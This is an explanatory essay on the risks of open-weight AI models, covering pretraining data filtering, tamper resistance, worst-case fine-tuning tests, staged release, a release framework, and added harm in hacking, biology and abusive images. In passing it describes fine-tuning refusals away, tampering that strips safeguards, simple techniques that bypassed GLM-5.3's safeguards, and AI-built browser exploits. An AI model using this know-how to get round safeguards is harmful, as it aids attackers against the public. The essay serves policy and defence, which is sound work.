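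O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with public multiple-choice questions that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge, common sense and reading were about as good as the unfiltered model's.

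The researchers then trained the filtered models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments to the weights) and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Training on harmless, unrelated text quickly undid one of those later safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

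Filtered models still did well on questions about dangerous information when the question came with a passage containing the answer. This matters for AI agents, which can find such passages by searching the web. Circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, did prevent models from using these passages. But no combination of defences held up when a model was both trained further and given such a passage.

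O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without a model's help. This is fair for a single passage, but less so for a long search through technical papers. Human experts find and use such material better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the same is true of models. If so, a model that lacks the relevant knowledge would still be less useful to an attacker than one that has it, even with a search tool, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test on large models.

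The researchers also trained models on biology papers that another AI had rewritten to be wrong. This did little to protect the models, and they sometimes scored higher on the dangerous questions afterwards.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

The 305 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of what each model originally trained on. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) treats this amount of data as the most an attacker would need to recover the lost knowledge, and puts the computing cost at less than $100.

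O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing power is not much of an obstacle, but they expect the data to be a bigger one. The harmless documents and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a dangerous collection would probably take rarer expertise. But they write that nobody understands how good the data would have to be.

Maiwald and colleagues studied a case where the attacker already has the data. They trained protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as ordinary language models learn patterns in text. The models had 8 million to 3 billion weights, and some were trained on data with viral proteins filtered out. This filtering made them worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left their other abilities almost unchanged.

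Filtering had a larger effect on bigger models. As the unfiltered models grew from the smallest size to the largest, they became much better at predicting the effects of mutations. The filtered models made 99% of that improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36% of it on viral ones.

Further training on the proteins that had been filtered out restored almost all the lost performance. The most expensive case, on the largest model, cost $47 to $79 in computing. Filtering therefore seems to protect a model mainly when the missing data is hard to get, and much less when scientists share it freely.

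### Why filtering did little in gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full biology datasets. The two models did about equally well on biology tests, so halving the data had no substantial effect.

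This result conflicts with *Deep Ignorance* less than it seems to. A model trained on half of a large collection of biology papers can still learn most of its content, because papers repeat one another. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document, even if that meant losing harmless ones. The OpenAI comparison is also inexact, since gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in other ways. Casper and colleagues add that developers rarely publish how much data they filtered, which makes it hard to tell why one attempt works and another fails.

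The subject matters as well as the amount. A technical fact usually appears in a small number of documents, and a model that isn't trained on them is unlikely to work it out. But when two other groups removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from the training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. Those groups suggested that a model has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this is true of attitudes, which don't depend on precise knowledge, but not of scientific facts.

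Work on emergent misalignment also suggests that malice would be hard to filter out of training data. The text that most strongly activated a model's malicious features included stories about villains, so a filter would have to remove a lot of fiction. Even then, a model might learn what cruelty is from history or the news.

Another reason hacking knowledge is hard to filter out of training data is that it also helps programmers find and repair flaws, so removing it would make the model worse at ordinary security work. Much of a model's hacking ability may not come from texts about hacking. Wallace and colleagues found that when gpt-oss failed at security exercises, the cause was usually a general weakness, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. A model that gets better at long tasks in general will probably get better at hacking too, whatever its developer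 removed from the training data.

Nobody has publicly tested how long strict filtering holds in a model near the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models. The protein results suggest that filtering works better as models grow, but Casper and colleagues warn that larger models might need more thorough filtering because they learn more from each example. A developer may also discover a mistake only after a long training run, and might then have to start again.

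### Training a model to resist changes

Other methods try to make a finished model hard to alter. Researchers have published dozens of them, but so far they have failed under independent testing. Developers often report that their defence withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues write that when other researchers test such defences, the best last for several hundred training steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

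*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common set of tests because earlier studies had used such different ones. It examined 21 open-weight models, including five versions of a Llama model with published defences. Each lost its safeguards to at least one kind of tampering while keeping at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. Most of the models were small, and the study tested refusals rather than missing knowledge, so it provides little evidence about filtering. It does help explain why published defences look better than they are, since a defence has to withstand every kind of tampering but its inventors may have tested only a few.

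Methods that work on a finished model may also hide knowledge rather than remove it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared filtering the training text with "unlearning", which suppresses knowledge after pretraining, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In models with 1.8 billion weights, it took 13 times as much retraining to undo the removal of individual medical tokens from the training text as to undo unlearning. The difference grew with the size of the model.

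Casper and colleagues suggested that tamper resistance might work better if developers built it in during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried this, again with medicine. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then used some of it in reverse. An ordinary training step changes the weights like this:

θ(new) = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L is the prediction error, ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. After every 50 of these steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step the other way on the medical text:

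θ(new) = θ + cη∇L(θ)

This makes the model worse at predicting medical writing, and c controls the strength of this effect. The actual training algorithm is a more elaborate version of both steps. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model then needed to predict such text as well as a model trained on everything.

| Weights | Filtering documents | Filtering tokens | Filtering documents, then unlearning | Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining |
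|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression made the knowledge about 20 times as hard to restore as filtering documents alone. This advantage grew with every increase in size, which is encouraging. But restoring the knowledge still took very little training: 2.09 million tokens, or about one ten-thousandth of what that model trained on. These figures aren't comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which used a different measure of recovery. Suppression also made the largest model somewhat worse at biology questions than filtering alone did.

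Another idea is to train dangerous knowledge into a separate part of the model and delete that part before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that training one model this way gives the developer two versions, a full one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. Thinking Machines, the American developer of the open-weight Inkling models, lists this as a research aim in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have shown that the method works only at small scale.

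### Testing the most dangerous version

A developer that can't rely on safeguards to last can assume they will fail and estimate how much harm the model could then do. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods to make private versions of gpt-oss that refused almost no requests and were as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

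The threshold for danger was OpenAI's "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues compared the altered models with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below that level. In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a web browser.

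Extra training helped even less with hacking. The altered model scored below o3 on every test, and neither could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, even after this training.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what open-weight models could do in biology. That estimate may be too high, because they compared an altered gpt-oss with rivals they had not altered in the same way. Other choices could have made the model look safer than it is. They used little training data and simple tools, and did not try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The tests were also proxies for real attacks, and some results were noisy.

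The test's method is more useful than its reassuring result, which applies only to one model from 2025. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued. Casper and colleagues note that there is no standard way to run such a test. A developer could pass easily by making a half-hearted attempt to misuse its own model, and outsiders would struggle to tell how hard it had tried.

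These tests also cost more than most safety tests because the developer has to train several versions of the model and hire experts to judge the results. A small open developer may not be able to afford to simulate the kind of attacker that OpenAI imagined.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can learn more about a model by letting a few people use it before publishing the weights. Z.AI gave selected security partners two weeks of early access to GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, Axios reports. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to stay registered while they use the most capable hacking models.

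A two-week delay is long enough to find some serious problems and repair urgent flaws in widely used software, but it gives companies little time to install the repairs. Once it ends, attackers have the same model as defenders. A longer delay would help defenders more but would also hold up researchers and everyone else who needs the weights.

A developer could let people use a model without giving them all of it, for example by publishing most of its layers and running the rest on its own servers. Every answer would then depend on the developer, which could refuse to help with an attack. But the user's and developer's computers would have to exchange data constantly, which would slow the model, and an attacker might be able to reconstruct the missing layers if they are only a small part of it.

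Developers could also encrypt a model so that it works only on inputs they have approved. Casper and colleagues report that current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, hundreds of times fewer than even the *Deep Ignorance* models have. They see both approaches as possible steps before full release rather than as replacements for it.

### Tracing copies

After releasing a model, a developer can't see who is using it, but investigators may still be able to trace where a copy came from. Tracing can help websites find and remove harmful versions and lets researchers study how a model spreads, but it doesn't stop anyone from misusing the model.

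Watermarks are one such safeguard. Some rely on software that hides a pattern in a model's answers, but users can switch that software off. Others are built into the weights and are harder to remove on purpose, but they can disappear when someone fine-tunes the model, merges it with another or compresses it to fit on a smaller computer.

Researchers can also compare the weights of two models to see whether one descends from the other. This works for simple cases, but mapping how all the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons, and existing methods can't yet trace the ancestry of a model merged from several parents. Such family trees can be complicated. Marin's Snowball, for example, has 14 ancestors.

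A third approach would let developers prove how they trained a model, for instance that they left out a certain kind of data. The cryptography exists, but it is far too slow for a training run over trillions of tokens. If it became practical, people who download a model could check a developer's claim to have left out certain data.

This gives hosting websites more responsibility, because they are among the few places where anyone can still check who is downloading a model. Tse and colleagues observe that even there, the original developer's acceptable-use rules often disappear when someone uploads an altered version.

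### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Each of these methods can fail, so a developer still has to decide how capable a model can be before it is too dangerous to publish. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI published a framework that sets out four factors for that decision.

| Factor | What it covers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment (E) | Where, how and under what rules people use the model | Anyone can use it anywhere, with no central monitoring |
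| Threat source (T) | The people, mistakes and faults that could cause harm | The developer can't exclude dangerous users |
| Enabling capability (C) | The abilities that make a particular harm possible | The developer must count what a skilled team could add by further training |
| Societal resilience (R) | How well society can withstand harm and recover | Defenders can study and adapt the model too |

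The first three factors, E, T and C, together determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth, R, determines how much of that danger society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when E, T and C outweigh R. Tse and colleagues give the factors no units and ask for a judgement of all four together rather than a calculation.

An open-weight model should face a lower limit on dangerous capabilities than a closed one. Suppose two models are equally able to help with a hazardous laboratory technique. The company that runs the closed model can refuse most requests for such help, verify customers' identities and close suspicious accounts, so the model might stay within its limit. The developer of the open-weight model has to assume that someone will remove the refusals and that anyone may then use the modified model.

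Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user who might change a model's weights: ordinary users who rely on existing tools, skilled developers with a single powerful computer, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of the original developer. Changing the largest models takes expensive hardware, which limits the danger from the first two groups with those models. That limit matters less if a better-equipped group publishes its modified model.

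The amount of testing a model needs should depend on how it compares with the closed models already available. A model ahead of the closed frontier needs the most tests, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One level with the frontier needs standard tests, and one well behind it needs only light checks. Developers should test again after any important change to the model or how they release it. They should also review their thresholds from time to time, in case a series of acceptable releases has added up to an unacceptable risk.

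The framework is stricter than what most open-weight developers have reported doing, even though a company with much to gain from open release helped write it. But it doesn't specify how much lower the limit for open-weight models should be, or how close a model must come to the frontier to count as level with it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out, and a developer could reasonably argue that a gap of that size calls for either standard tests or light ones.

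Resilience is the hardest factor to apply. Tse and colleagues write that the right threshold depends on the society receiving the model, and countries differ greatly in how well they can detect an outbreak or repair a hacked hospital network. A developer can't publish weights only for well-prepared countries, so a cautious one would have to set its threshold for the least prepared. Tse and colleagues also suggest that thresholds could rise as open communities get better at finding threats. If defences fall behind instead, a developer can lower the threshold for its next model but can't withdraw the weights it has already published.

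## What open release adds to harm and to defence

Nobody can withdraw published weights, so a developer has to judge beforehand how much harm a release would add. The marginal-risk approach, which Kapoor and colleagues developed in 2024, divides that judgement into six steps.

### Six steps for estimating the added harm

The steps come from threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out how someone might attack a system. Targeted phishing, in which a fraudster writes an email to trick a particular person, illustrates the steps.

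1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone fraudster works differently from a state agency.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models. Fraudsters have written convincing emails by hand for decades.
3. List the existing defences. Email services and operating systems already filter out many phishing messages.
4. Look for evidence that open models make things worse. Filters can catch a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it, so a supply of AI-written emails may add less harm than it seems to.
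5. Ask how easily people could build new defences. Email companies could train better detectors, perhaps using open models.
6. State what remains uncertain, such as how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

The fourth step needs a baseline. One choice is the world without the new model. Another is a world in which the developer sells access to the model but keeps the weights private. With that second baseline, the answer depends on how well the developer's safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that they work well.

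They checked seven earlier misuse studies against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. The gaps help explain why experts disagreed so much. A researcher who measures what a model can do may be alarmed by it, while one who starts from what people can already find online may not be.

The method isn't enough for a developer to decide whether to publish a model. It leaves out the benefits of a release and the downsides of holding the model back, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

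### Software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to automated searches for software flaws and judged the added risk to be low. Attackers and defenders already used tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual input until something breaks. Defenders also paid rewards to people who reported flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model to automate the search for flaws. But their judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

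Models have since become much better at hacking. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, an Epoch AI report by Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), tested GLM-5.3 on the "patch gap" in Firefox. This is the time between Mozilla publishing the code for a fix and users receiving it, when attackers can study the fix to learn about the flaw. GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each. The attacks could have stolen files from a user who merely visited a malicious web page.

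A closed model could already do similar work. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes, and another eight from 21 Windows fixes. But Anthropic had given that model only to selected defenders, while anyone can download GLM-5.3, so the release gave more people access to an existing ability.

A comparison with closed release must also consider safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but others have found similar weaknesses. Ament and colleagues met no refusals from any company that hosted GLM-5.3 for them, and CAISI found that the safeguards of the model's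 predecessor, GLM-5.2, allowed help with developing exploits.

Z.AI's own service was among those that didn't refuse, so some of the added risk came from weak safeguards rather than open weights. If Z.AI had kept the weights private and run the same service, GLM-5.3 would have been almost as easy to misuse at first, but Z.AI could have tightened its safeguards after reading Epoch AI's report.

The figure of $1,000 covers only the attack itself. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including building a realistic test environment, so the first attacker would pay far more than $1,000. Later attackers might avoid much of that extra cost if someone shared or sold the set-up. A similar amount spent on Google's Chrome browser produced no working attack, though stronger open-weight models might succeed. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models will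 help attackers or defenders more overall.

Evidence of real attacks with open models is thinner. A consultant at GuidePoint Security told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). These discussions don't show that anyone used the model successfully. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) cites better evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks, but it comes from AI companies, which can monitor only their own services. Nobody can similarly monitor people running downloaded models, so a lack of reported cases is weak evidence that attacks with them are rare.

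### What defenders gain from the same abilities

Firefox also provides the best example of AI helping defenders. Mozilla's team used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 security flaws, which it fixed in Firefox 148. An early version of Mythos Preview then led to 271 fixes in Firefox 150, according to a Mozilla statement quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change both to better models and to better techniques for directing them and filtering their results.

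These gains came from closed models, so they show only what an open model of similar ability could do for defenders. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems. Graphistry, a software company, told Axios that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, was the first open-weight model it would recommend for cybersecurity work close to the standard of the best closed models.

Epoch AI's experiment also helped Firefox. The attacks on the most recent versions relied partly on an unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release.

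But attackers can study every published patch to learn how to attack users who haven't installed it, and defenders with AI now produce many more patches. The added risk from open models in this field is no longer low. How much harm follows will depend heavily on how quickly patches reach users.

### Biology

Open language models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cited two early studies in which language models did not significantly increase people's access to the information needed for an attack. They also suggested that information might not be the main obstacle. Laboratory work takes practical skill, which people usually learn from others or by repeated failure.

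*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help beginners acquire that skill. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Over eight weeks, each participant worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

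The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, or 5.2%, compared with five of the 76 without it, or 6.6%. The ratio between the two rates is

(4 / 77) / (5 / 76) ≈ 0.79

This ratio is very uncertain because so few people succeeded. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. At the upper limit, about 17% of beginners with AI would finish, compared with 6.6% without it.

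Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with AI succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

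The beginners' experience shows why a model that scores well on a biology test may not help people succeed in the laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. People who used AI rated it less helpful at the end of the trial than in the second week.

The trial included no open-weight models, but its results are still relevant to them. People who download a model's weights can also avoid a company's filters. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to ten months in general ability, they had probably reached the level of the trial's models by about spring 2026. The trial is therefore a reasonable guide to how much those open models could help a beginner, provided the models' knowledge of biology kept pace with their general ability. It is a poor guide to newer models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it doesn't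 show how much AI could help a trained biologist or a team.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to their closed models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would give beginners meaningful help in making biological weapons. The trial suggests that this help was still limited in mid-2025. But being wrong would do much more harm here than in software, where new defences arrive faster.

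### Abusive images

Sexual images of people made without their consent are the clearest case of harm from open models. Before these models existed, people had long used Photoshop to make such images, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had generated more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.

Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless judged that open image models added considerable risk. Someone can fine-tune one to depict a particular person, then share the altered model with people who have no technical skill. Many of these models run on a laptop or a phone, and users can easily get round any built-in restrictions. Several incidents with real victims had already been documented by early 2024. Kapoor and colleagues also feared that the volume of AI-made child sexual abuse material could overwhelm the police.

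Bengio and colleagues describe AI-made intimate images as a well-documented harm, but they found little systematic data on how common or severe the abuse is. Without that data, it is hard to say how much of the abuse open models cause and how much would happen anyway with closed models or ordinary editing software.

Model-level defences against non-consensual intimate images come too late, because the models used to make them are small, old and widely copied. Kapoor and colleagues instead suggest limiting the spread of the images and of models altered to produce them. Social media companies can remove the images, and the non-profit Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known images across several sites. Laws can punish the people who make or share them. These measures don't reach everyone, because people can still exchange files through private and encrypted channels.

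Watermarks that identify AI-made pictures help little, because people who run a downloaded model can leave them out or remove them, as Tse and colleagues point out. A watermark also would not undo the harm to the person in the picture.

These images also show a weakness in policies that focus on the most capable models. An image generator can cause serious harm without being near the frontier, so a test for advanced skill in hacking or biology would never flag it.

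### Whether the lag gives society time to prepare

For hacking and biology, the fact that open-weight models trail closed ones may itself be a form of protection. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. How much this helps depends on how long defenders take. If a defender needs P months to prepare and open models arrive after L months, then

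time at risk = P − L

when P is longer than L, and zero otherwise. This assumes that the defender can start on the day the closed model appears, and that nobody misuses the closed model in the meantime.

In hacking, where L is four to seven months, a software company that needs three months to find and repair its worst flaws would be ready in time. A hospital network that needs three years to replace its old equipment would be at risk for 29 to 32 months. Extending the lag from four months to seven would eliminate the two months of risk for an organisation that needs six months to prepare, but would only shorten the hospital network's period of risk from 32 months to 29.

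Events in 2026 provided a partial test. The defenders in Project Glasswing got Mythos Preview in April and found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August. Like Mythos Preview, it can build complete exploits without human help, though Fasano and colleagues don't claim that the two models are equal. The defenders' lead of four or five months was therefore enough to find many flaws.

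The blogger jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that once flaws are found, the remaining hard part is deploying the fixes. Mozilla normally keeps detailed reports of security bugs private for several months after fixing them, partly to protect people who are slow to update. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days for each attack.

Browsers are also among the easiest programs to fix, because they usually update themselves. Banks, power grids and hospitals depend on many pieces of shared software and vary in how quickly they can install fixes. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* notes that Anthropic expects that securing critical infrastructure could take years.

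Defenders who can't use the closed model also lose much of the head start. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe complains that Anthropic withheld Mythos from most defenders while nearly comparable open models spread to attackers. He expects criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell stolen passwords. The complaint is only partly fair, since repairs for the flaws that Glasswing's members found protect everyone who installs them. But those members can't check software that another organisation wrote for its own use. That organisation may be unable to start preparing until a capable model becomes generally available, and the first one it can get may be an open-weight model.

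Governments can also waste the time. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that disputes in Washington and confusion about how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations.

Good evidence can take as long to produce as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it the following February. By then open-weight models had come close to the closed models in the trial, or soon would. A government that waits for such a trial may have no time left to prepare, but one that acts sooner may spend money on the wrong defences. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

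If defenders prepare slowly, the lag only postpones the harm, and the next generation of models arrives before they have dealt with the last. Preparing faster may then achieve more than lengthening the lag. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to send out, moving them from test versions to users faster, and not publishing several at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they fix. These measures would also help against closed models.

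### How open models can make AI safer

Open release also has safety benefits that the six steps leave out. One is scrutiny by outsiders, including people who are not researchers. Tse and colleagues note that security teams can rehearse attacks with the tools real attackers would use. Kapoor and colleagues point out that in earlier digital technology, people from the groups most affected by a fault often noticed it when developers had not.

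Another benefit is local control. A security team investigating a break-in may hold passwords, customer records and details of unrepaired flaws. With a downloaded model, it can analyse them without sending anything to an outside company. Local control also matters if an organisation's defences rely on a model, because the provider can't withdraw a downloaded copy the way Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June.

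Open models can also reduce dependence on a few suppliers. When many products use the same closed model, one fault can affect all of them at once. Kapoor and colleagues compare this with Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in widely used computer chips that exposed a large share of the world's machines to attack. Users can adapt open models in different ways, so their systems may be less likely to fail together. But this benefit depends on users starting from different models. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular open model can spread to everything people build on it.

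The broadest argument for open weights is that they limit the control any one company or government has over AI. A company that controls a closed model decides alone what the model will and won't do, who may use it and when to withdraw it. A government that can give orders to the company has some of the same power. As more people rely on AI for information, work and defence, abuse of this control becomes more dangerous. Once weights are open, no company or government can take back every copy or force every user to accept the same rules.

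Criminals gain this independence too, so the benefit and the danger have the same cause. Open weights spread power only partly, because a few companies still control the strongest models and the supply of chips.

It makes sense to judge these benefits as strictly as the harms, by what each release adds. The first strong open-weight model gives users an alternative to closed suppliers. The tenth model of similar quality adds much less independence, unless it comes from a country or company that people trust more, or works well in a language the others handle badly.

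### What governments have done

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the US government examine certain models in the 30 days before their release. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies its plan for doing so. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes the process as voluntary and reports that it would exempt open models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities would need testing, though an open-weight model might need it later if its abilities rose sharply.

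The exemption makes some sense in terms of added risk, because releasing an American open-weight model gives attackers little if anyone can already download stronger Chinese ones. That reasoning fails once the American model is stronger than the Chinese ones.

The White House seems to have reconsidered quickly. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models in the voluntary tests. Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) had reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so it is difficult for outsiders to tell which open models the tests now cover.

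An American scheme doesn't reach the Chinese companies that make most of the strongest open-weight models. CAISI has tested some of those models, but only after anyone could download them, so it can warn defenders but can't affect the decision to publish. It finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the model's release, and it published its findings on GLM-5.3's hacking abilities on 17 September, the month after that model came out.

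The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some of its obligations, as Kapoor and colleagues noted soon after negotiators agreed on the law.
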